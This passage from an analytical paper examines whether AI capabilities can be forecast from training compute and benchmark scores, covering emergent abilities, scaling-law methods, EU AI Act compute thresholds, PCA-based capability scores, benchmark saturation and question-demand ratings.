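Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores jumped at about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, models trained with around $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

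Experts can easily misread why a model fails. GPT-3, for example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even in its largest version, which was trained with about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed building a different kind of model. But greater scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which later succeeded at $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP without that change.

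An ability can appear at different amounts of training compute in different models, so regulators cannot look up a fixed amount for a dangerous one. The same arithmetic ability appeared in GPT-3 at about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP but in Google's LaMDA only at about $10^{23}$. Wei and colleagues stress that the amount needed is not a permanent property of the ability, and that better data could lower it.

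### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

In Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the jumps come mostly from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a task has $L$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and it scores only if every step is right. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

With ten steps this gives:

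| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that goes from 50% to 70% accuracy on each step has improved a lot, but its score on the whole task barely changes. Going from 90% to 99% raises that score from 35% to 90%. Someone who looked only at the scores in the middle column would think the ability had appeared suddenly, but the last column shows steady improvement.

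Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that solves 0.1% of ten-step problems has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such problems, which would make it seem to lack the ability completely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, scores on the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-bench depended on one of two all-or-nothing measures, either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark. They concede that errors are not independent, though treating them as independent matches the published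 curves quite well.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss was already falling in models whose scores were still close to random. However, they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, which ask only for a single label. They also could not use the falling loss to predict the scale at which a score would start to rise sharply.

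Some jumps also remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that the probability models give to the right answer on MMLU and a similar exam begins to improve only once pre-training loss falls below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues the same about other tasks, including modular arithmetic. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used as one test for emergence. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as emergence under their cut-off, although most people would call that a jump.

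Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in whether they have an ability at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that were trained to add numbers and differ only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On longer sums, the models' results fall into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. Adding numbers is very different from what a frontier model does, and it is unclear how much the random seed affects large training runs. Developers rarely repeat those runs, so it would be difficult to find out.

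Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the published examples. This gives an assessor only limited reassurance, because the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters for harm. A ten-step attack fails if any step fails, and a rise in its chance of success from 3% to 35% is a real change in risk even if every step improved gradually. Gradual improvement can give an assessor early warning, but only if the assessor knows what the steps are and can score them separately. The 35% figure applies when each step succeeds 90% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes. If the attacker notices each failed step and retries it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack succeeds 90% of the time.

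### Why task scores remain hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict from training compute than loss is, even though both depend on the same probabilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to how answers are marked. Marking converts the model's log probability for the right answer into an ordinary probability, then into a share of the probability given to the listed options, and finally into a mark of one or zero. The log probabilities correlated strongly with training compute, but the correlation weakened over these steps.

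Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. On a question with two options, a small model might give 3% probability to the right option, 2% to the wrong one and the rest to other words, and be marked correct. A larger model that gave 6% to the right option and 7% to the wrong one would be marked incorrect, despite doubling the probability of the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that larger models do tend to put more probability on wrong options as well as right ones, by amounts that vary enormously. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong answer too.

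In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as pre-training loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to extrapolate or showed no trend. Small changes in the experimental setup could also change the trend. Scores on a commonsense quiz rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

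A team at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy $Q$ directly from training compute $C$ with

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, for instance, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 65%. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of a benchmark called GSM8K.

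These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in much the same way, whereas Lourie and colleagues pooled models trained on different collections of text. Krajewski's team also left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because scores that low vary too much. Their formula thus works for abilities that have already appeared, within one developer's method of training, and over a fairly short extrapolation in compute. Leading developers increased their training compute four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a 6.7-fold increase is little more than a year's growth.

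### Forecasting from easier versions of a test

Newer methods forecast more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a model's accuracy on a task from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. The average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional formula. But for a dangerous ability that has not yet appeared, the earlier scores that the method relies on would all be zero.

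van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information out of models that score zero. They give each model part of a worked solution and measure how much help it needs. For example, they might put the whole solution in the prompt but hide half of its words. Delphi, a set of open models trained with increasing amounts of compute, scores close to zero on GSM8K until about $10^{22}$ FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from $9\times10^{18}$ FLOP upwards scores above 7%.

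More help and more compute turn out to have similar effects on accuracy. In its simplest form, the law that they fit is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of training compute, $H$ is the amount of help, the $\beta$s are constants, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They fit it to small models with many levels of help, then set $H$ to zero and $C$ to the size of the large model. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, and hints that came from blending in a stronger model's predictions, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. The true score was 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of it. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they used, hints cut the median error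 from 21 points to 4.3.

This is the strongest evidence so far that emergent capabilities can be predictable. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope safety teams can use the method to anticipate dangerous capabilities, but they have not yet tried it on safety evaluations. The method requires a verified solution to every problem, so to apply it to a dangerous laboratory procedure, someone would first have to write out the correct procedure. It also works better when developers train several copies of each small model. In the blending experiment, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the forecast used only one copy per size, which is all the Delphi developers had originally trained in most cases. Only one of the five model families was built as a series for this kind of forecast, so there is little evidence on how well the method works elsewhere.

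A developer could meet these conditions for a few tasks it already worries about, but a regulator usually could not, because it would need smaller models from the same family as the one it is assessing. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that most forecasting methods require either such a family or useful scores from many other models, and neither exists for a new architecture or a single training run.

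### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor guide to how well a model will perform individual tasks. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They defend it as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards they need.

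Compute has several practical strengths for that purpose. It is easy to calculate, and companies that rent out chips could help check a developer's figure without seeing how the model works. It is also hard to game, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a threshold spares small companies and concentrates the duties on those that can best afford them. Most important, a developer can estimate compute before there is a model to evaluate. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer will typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold.

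Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she raises relevant challenges but pays too little attention to what a threshold is supposed to do. Regulators can use compute as a filter without claiming that every model above the threshold is dangerous.

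This reply works for harmless models above the threshold, because closer examination can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below it, which may never be examined. In the EU, the Commission would have to notice them and designate them individually. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest where small models can become surprisingly capable, and there is evidence that they can. Reaching 80% on GSM8K once took a model with about 34 billion parameters, according to Erben and colleagues. Developers later raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by specialised fine-tuning on synthetic data, using about 2% of the original training compute. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63%. These small models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, which is some reassurance for a law about general-purpose AI, but less so if the worry is one dangerous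 skill.

### Capability that the count misses

Erben and colleagues report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, partly because developers now gain more from work done after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this later work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP, well below the legal threshold, could then perform like one trained with $10^{25}$ to $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP without these improvements.

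Improving an existing model may take very little compute. The research institute AllenAI built its Tülu 405B model on one that had taken about $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Training it to prefer useful answers took about $5\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or one part in 80,000, and raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. Training for reasoning takes more compute. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning, and the gains were disproportionately large. Erben and colleagues propose that developers need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the authorities ask for them. Reasoning training like DeepSeek's would fall within that exemption if it used slightly less compute.

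In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and then learns from them. The simple formula, $6ND$, can also undercount this kind of training because it covers only the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Choosing each move took about 500 times as many operations as learning from it. Erben and colleagues would count the operations used for both the attempts and the learning.

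Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. If the estimate is right, ranking the two models by training compute would put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 generally performs better.

The legal count excludes compute used when people run a model. A model of Llama 3.1 405B's size needs about $8\times10^{11}$ operations to write one token. Letting it reason for 100,000 tokens before it answers takes about $8\times10^{16}$ FLOP, roughly two billionths of its training compute, yet the extra reasoning can make a hard problem solvable. Training still affects how much a model gains from extra compute during use. Krajewski and colleagues gave models repeated attempts at programming problems and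 found that the success rate rose faster with the number of attempts in models that had more training compute.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", makes it unclear whose compute to count. Erben and colleagues propose counting the operations the teacher performs during the student's training, but not those used to train the teacher. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters learns from Llama 3.1 405B over 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP and the teacher's predictions take $8.1\times10^{24}$, for a total of $8.6\times10^{24}$, just under the threshold. If the student instead learned from ordinary text that the teacher had written in advance, and that other models could also use, only the $4.8\times10^{23}$ would count. Neither total includes the $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP used to train the teacher.

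Erben and colleagues made this choice for a practical reason: nobody knows how to work out what share of a teacher's training ends up in its student. But Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the total, so their treatment of text written in advance is hard to reconcile with the Act. What to include is also contested. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default everything that contributes directly to the final weights.

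### How many models the threshold should catch

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP. They argue that a threshold of $10^{25}$ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

The exact number of models above either threshold is unknown because developers seldom report their training compute. The study's projections for the number of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007. A regulator could examine 25 models closely but could hardly do the same for 2,000.

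Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It has to rise to pick out each new generation of leading models as their training compute grows, but fall to cover every model with a given dangerous ability as developers learn to reach that ability with less compute. Suppose that each year leading models' compute quadruples and the compute needed for some ability halves. After three years, a threshold that began at $10^{25}$ FLOP would have to be $6.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP for the first purpose and $1.25\times10^{24}$ FLOP for the second. These differ by a factor of about 500, so no single threshold could serve both purposes.

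The Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities supports the first purpose, and its focus on harm supports the second. Choosing between them would require knowing which capabilities lead to systemic risk, and Erben and colleagues write that this relationship "remains poorly understood". If the threshold were raised to $10^{26}$ FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, but would have to justify this by its capabilities or impact, without relying on the compute figure.

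## Whether benchmark scores predict ability on untested tasks

A statistician could still object to premise (3) on the grounds that an assessor doesn't need to know why abilities go together. If models that do well at mathematics nearly always do well at science, programming and reading too, an assessor can test a few abilities and infer the rest.

The regularity still holds for models from 2026, but most of the evidence for it concerns how new models will do on tests that other models have already taken. An assessor worried about a dangerous task often has to predict performance on a task that no model has been scored on.

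### Turning many scores into a few

The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. To put the benchmarks on one scale, the analyst subtracts each benchmark's average from its scores and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Each model is then a point in a space with one dimension per benchmark. The points form a round cloud if scores on different benchmarks are unrelated, and a long, thin one if models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first component, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. Each later component is the longest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

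Each component accounts for a share of the total variation. If every pair among $k$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$ (0 for unrelated scores, 1 for scores that move in perfect step), the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 give 75%. So a large first component is mostly another way of saying that the scores correlate.

These percentages also make predictions sound more precise than they are. If the first component accounts for 80% of the variance in models' scores on a benchmark, the other 20% leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.45$ standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a prediction from the first component alone would typically be off by about 9 points.

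### One ability or three

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 open base models on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

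Ruan and colleagues then used the components to make forecasts, a harder test than describing existing scores. They fitted a curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. They did this for tasks including four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were accurate even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance, and much more accurate than forecasts from training compute. The curves, which they had published in advance, also held for later models, including Llama 3.1 405B. From ordinary benchmarks and the results of weaker models, they could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, over many rounds of action.

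Psychologists have long known that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, at about 0.45 to 0.50. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a higher average correlation, 0.73, among 12 tests on 591 models. They used factor analysis, a method related to PCA that is meant to separate what tests have in common from what is specific to each. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit the data, so they settled on one narrower factor that combined knowledge and reading.

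In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. Models that developers had tuned to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on language modelling, so a change that improves one ability might harm another. The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small number of models.

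The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because none of the three studies found a set of unrelated abilities. Burnell and colleagues' factors also correlate with one another, and one of them rests on tests of language modelling that the other two studies left out. The number of factors an analysis finds depends on which tests it includes and on its rule for deciding how many factors to keep.

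### Whether the pattern holds for current models

All the models in those studies are now obsolete. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, repeated the analysis on scores that Artificial Analysis was publishing in July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, almost exactly what Ruan and colleagues had found two years earlier, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of tools did not form a separate factor. This is good evidence for a general factor, since exam questions and office work are not much alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across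 ten benchmarks and 156 models.

It is less clear what the factor measures. In Zhu's data, a model's release date alone explains about half of the factor's variation. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in older open models is largely a stand-in for size. On either reading, the pattern arises partly because larger and later models are better across tasks. That helps an assessor distinguish a 2026 model from a 2023 one, but is much less help in distinguishing two leading models released around the same time.

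A benchmark can track general ability closely across all models but much less closely among the leading ones. Suppose its scores correlate with general ability at 0.9 across all models. Among leading models, if the standard deviation of general ability is only a quarter as large and the variation specific to the benchmark is unchanged, the correlation falls to about 0.46. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a similar weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance in scores fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence at most, and Zhu's much larger sample does not show the correlations between benchmarks breaking down.

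The common factor also depends on which tests are chosen. In Ilić and Gignac's data, three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were in effect one test counted three times. The neuropsychological study interprets its own strong factor as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. A common factor among a set of tests is weak evidence about an ability that none of them measures.

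Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark from the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one, but they reduced squared error by only about 4% of a benchmark's total variation, and with methods based on decision trees the single factor did better. Summarizing a model's results in one number therefore loses little for most purposes, but someone assessing one rare ability has more reason to care about what that number leaves out.

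### A capability score with GPT-4o as the cut-off

Hobbhahn and colleagues turned this research into a legal test. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (examination questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of a competition mathematics set called MATH, and HumanEval (short programming problems). The first component accounted for 69% of the variation, less than in Ruan and colleagues' data. With every score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, a model's position on it is

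$$2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro}+3.27\,\text{GPQA}+2.30\,\text{MATH}+1.98\,\text{HumanEval}-5.25$$

The coefficients differ mainly because scores spread more widely on some benchmarks than on others. Once that is allowed for, the four count almost equally. A model has high-impact capabilities if its capability score is at least that of the reference model, here GPT-4o. These are five of the 33, with benchmark results in per cent:

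| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH, level 5 | HumanEval | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.107 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.523 |

Developers would run the tests in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, below 40% on GPQA-diamond, or below 45% on MATH would need no further testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer these percentages only as illustrations.

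Their choice of GPT-4o as the reference is also illustrative. Nine of the 33 models pass with it. They say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025, and that with o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two of the 33 would pass.

The table is a proof of concept, and the researchers say it contains many known failures. DeepSeek-R1 comes third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Other entries look wrong too. Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, has 8% on MMLU-Pro but 73% on the hardest competition mathematics, slightly more than o1-preview. The researchers filled some gaps in the table with statistical estimates, and the 73% may be one of them. Errors like these weaken the correlations, so 69% may understate how closely scores on the four benchmarks are related.

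Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is by altering the data and measuring agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.91. Leaving out any one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93, and leaving out two gave between 0.80 and 0.88. When they removed 30 of the 33 models at random and recalculated the weights from the other three, tau still averaged 0.81. They call the method "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but add that a real implementation would need a more rigorous analysis.

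This is more reassuring about the ranking as a whole than about the classification. A tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order. Models with similar scores swap most easily, and a swap near the threshold can change how a model is classified. The test with three models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because when scores rise and fall together, almost any set of positive weights gives a similar order. The researchers themselves expect a plain average to closely match their score.

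### Four questions short

Mistral Large misses the threshold by 0.051. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so each correct answer counts for $3.27/198\approx 0.0165$, and the model needed four more to pass the threshold. It answered 83 correctly, compared with 87 for GPT-4o.

A gap of four questions is well within chance. If the 198 questions are a sample from a larger pool of equally hard ones, a model that gets 42% of them right has a standard error of

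$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42\times0.58}{198}}\approx 3.5\text{ percentage points}$$

or about seven questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues would average three runs of the test, which evens out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions the test contains. GPT-4o itself clears the 40% hurdle on this benchmark by only seven questions. On a fresh set of the same difficulty it would have about a one in seven chance of falling below, and the model that defines high-impact capabilities would then leave the procedure without them.

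The ranking also depends on each benchmark's weight. Mistral Large beats GPT-4o by eight points in mathematics and loses on the other three benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe a simpler version of their method in which the four benchmarks count equally or the authority sets the weights. GPT-4o stays ahead with equal weights, but Mistral Large would overtake it if mathematics counted for 29% instead of 25%.

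Every threshold has borderline cases. A regulator could handle them by setting a margin of error around the threshold and looking more closely at any model that scores within it. A model that scores well away from the threshold, but on the wrong side, is a more serious problem.

### Where the score and the compute rule disagree

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is nearly four times the legal threshold, so the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its capability score is 0.523, and its gap to GPT-4o is equivalent to 28 questions on GPQA-diamond, far more than chance would explain. Under the staged procedure, the model would drop out at the second stage.

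Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, does the reverse, passing with a score of 1.108. By the formula $6ND$, a model with 72 billion parameters exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP only if it is trained on more than about 23 trillion tokens. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion, which gives about $7.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so the presumption does not apply unless later training added more than a quarter to the total. Qwen's pass is less secure than Llama's failure because its margin over GPT-4o amounts to only seven GPQA questions.

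So a model trained with about a fifth of the compute gets the higher score, and the two methods sort the pair in opposite ways. This is unsurprising given the findings of Ruan and colleagues. Within a family of models, they found that the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, but families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Unlike an operation count, a capability score can reflect that difference. The score is probably the better measure of general ability, and a provider in Meta's position could use it as evidence against the presumption. Neither method has been checked against anyone's ability to cause harm with these models, so we can't tell from the disagreement which model is more dangerous.

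### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This is a particular problem for the AI Act because its test of high-impact capabilities compares models with the most advanced ones, and saturation affects those models' scores first.

HumanEval was the first of the six benchmarks Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest to stop being useful. The three best scores in their table are 97%, 95% and 94%, and they thought it plausible that by May 2025 the benchmark no longer separated the leading models. They described MMLU-Pro as possibly almost saturated. They judged level 5 of MATH still usable in February 2025, although o3-mini had already scored 95% on it. GPQA-diamond stayed useful for longer, but Krakauer, using scores up to December 2025, fits the best results with a curve that levels off at 92%. Hobbhahn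 and colleagues' formal rule counts a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the ceiling. That is very strict when the ceiling is 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys and a model that answers them correctly will lose marks. They would allow the regulator to lower the ceiling for this reason.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Hobbhahn and colleagues had proposed using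 a subset of 50 problems to keep costs down. Scores on that subset would have had a standard error of up to 7 percentage points even if every problem had been sound.

Their requirement that benchmarks be public makes this kind of leak more likely. Developers can test their own models only if they have the questions, and once the questions are on the internet, they tend to end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep some questions hidden to check for this.

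Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing saturated benchmarks every six months. This keeps the method usable, but the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. A capability score of 0.99 can't be interpreted on a new set of benchmarks until somebody runs the reference model on them. Waiting too long to replace benchmarks also distorts the results, because PCA divides each score by the benchmark's spread. If the models in the table all score between 95% and 98%, an accidental difference of one point counts for as much as a difference of many points did before.

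### Rating what each question demands

Burden and colleagues object to averaging raw benchmark scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty. A ten-point gain from 90% means more than one from 30%. They prefer a method called annotated demand levels (ADeLe), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025. It first rates how much of each ability a question demands. Finding the first sign of an intruder in a long server log, for example, demands a lot of attention and search but hardly any arithmetic.

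The method works as follows:

1. Experts write a rubric for each ability, with levels that start at zero. A language model applies the rubrics to more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and people check a sample of its ratings.
2. The model under assessment answers the questions. For each ability, the assessor groups the questions by level, leaving out any that demand more of some other ability. The level at which the model succeeds half the time is its score for that ability.
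3. A separate program learns from these results how the demands of a question relate to the model's chance of answering it.
4. To predict success on a new question, the assessor has the question rated by the same rubrics and gives the ratings to the program.

Burden and colleagues report that predictions made this way routinely reach an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. AUROC is the probability that the program, given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. At 0.85, the program misorders about one such pair in seven. AUROC measures only this ordering, so a program could reach 0.85 and still greatly overestimate how often the model will succeed.

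ADeLe comes closer than PCA to what premise (3) requires. Ruan and colleagues' curves predict performance on a task from other models' results on that same task, whereas ADeLe needs only a rating of what a new question demands. ADeLe also handles saturation better, because the assessor can add harder questions and keep the same scale.

The scale is least certain at the top. Burden and colleagues would like the levels to correspond to human ability, so that about one person in ten can do a task at level 1, one in a thousand at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5. To confirm a level 5 directly, researchers would need to test about 100,000 people to expect one success. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier levels or recruiting experts for the hardest questions. The present scale lacks this human calibration, but o1 already averages 5.33 on it, so today's leading models are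 in the range where researchers would have to rely mostly on extrapolation.

### How general is general-purpose

Burden and colleagues use ADeLe to decide the earlier legal question of whether a model is general-purpose. They combine the model's levels in their four domains into one number and compare it with a threshold.

In principle, the choice of average could change whether a model counts as general-purpose. A model with levels 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4, a geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) of about 3.3, and a harmonic mean (four divided by the sum of the reciprocals) of 2.5. With a threshold of 3.5, the model would be general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean. A regulator who thinks one serious weakness should keep a model from counting as general-purpose should prefer the harmonic mean.

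Burden and colleagues calculated all three means for 15 models, from OpenAI's old Babbage to o1, and the three never differed by more than 0.14 for any model. Going by their published averages, the same models pass whichever mean is used, at every threshold they tried from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The models' profiles are too even for the choice to matter, which again reflects the common factor. All 15 are general language models, though, and a specialist such as ESM3 might well have a profile uneven enough to separate the three means.

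The threshold makes a large difference. At 3.5, eight of the 15 models are general-purpose, at 4.0 four are, and at 4.5 only o1 is. Burden and colleagues consider 4.0 a sensible setting that matches intuition, and they count GPT-4o among the models that qualify there, but their table gives it an arithmetic mean of only 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B also fails, with 3.73. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to imitate its own reasoning model passes with 4.13. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted a law on general-purpose AI to cover that model and not GPT-4o.

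Burden and colleagues also consider requiring a model to reach the threshold in only some of the domains, such as three of the four. A model that is weak in one domain can then still qualify, but a small change in the required number of domains changes how several models near the threshold are classified. Burden and colleagues leave the numbers to the authorities and recommend regular review.

### From ordinary questions to a dangerous task

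Suppose an assessor has a trustworthy general score for a model and wants to know whether the model can do some dangerous task. Everything depends on how closely that task follows general ability. For illustration, let both be normally distributed across models, and let the task become dangerous at two standard deviations above the average. The chance that a model reaches the dangerous level is then:

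| General score (standard deviations above average) | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.04% | almost nil |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 37% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% | 99.7% |

The probability is reassuring in every column for an average model, but for a leading model it ranges from 28% to near certainty, and the assessor does not know which column applies. Finding out would require scoring many models on the dangerous task, which nobody has done for most such tasks. Using a correlation from ordinary benchmarks instead is a guess, because those benchmarks were not chosen to resemble handling pathogens or attacking a hospital.

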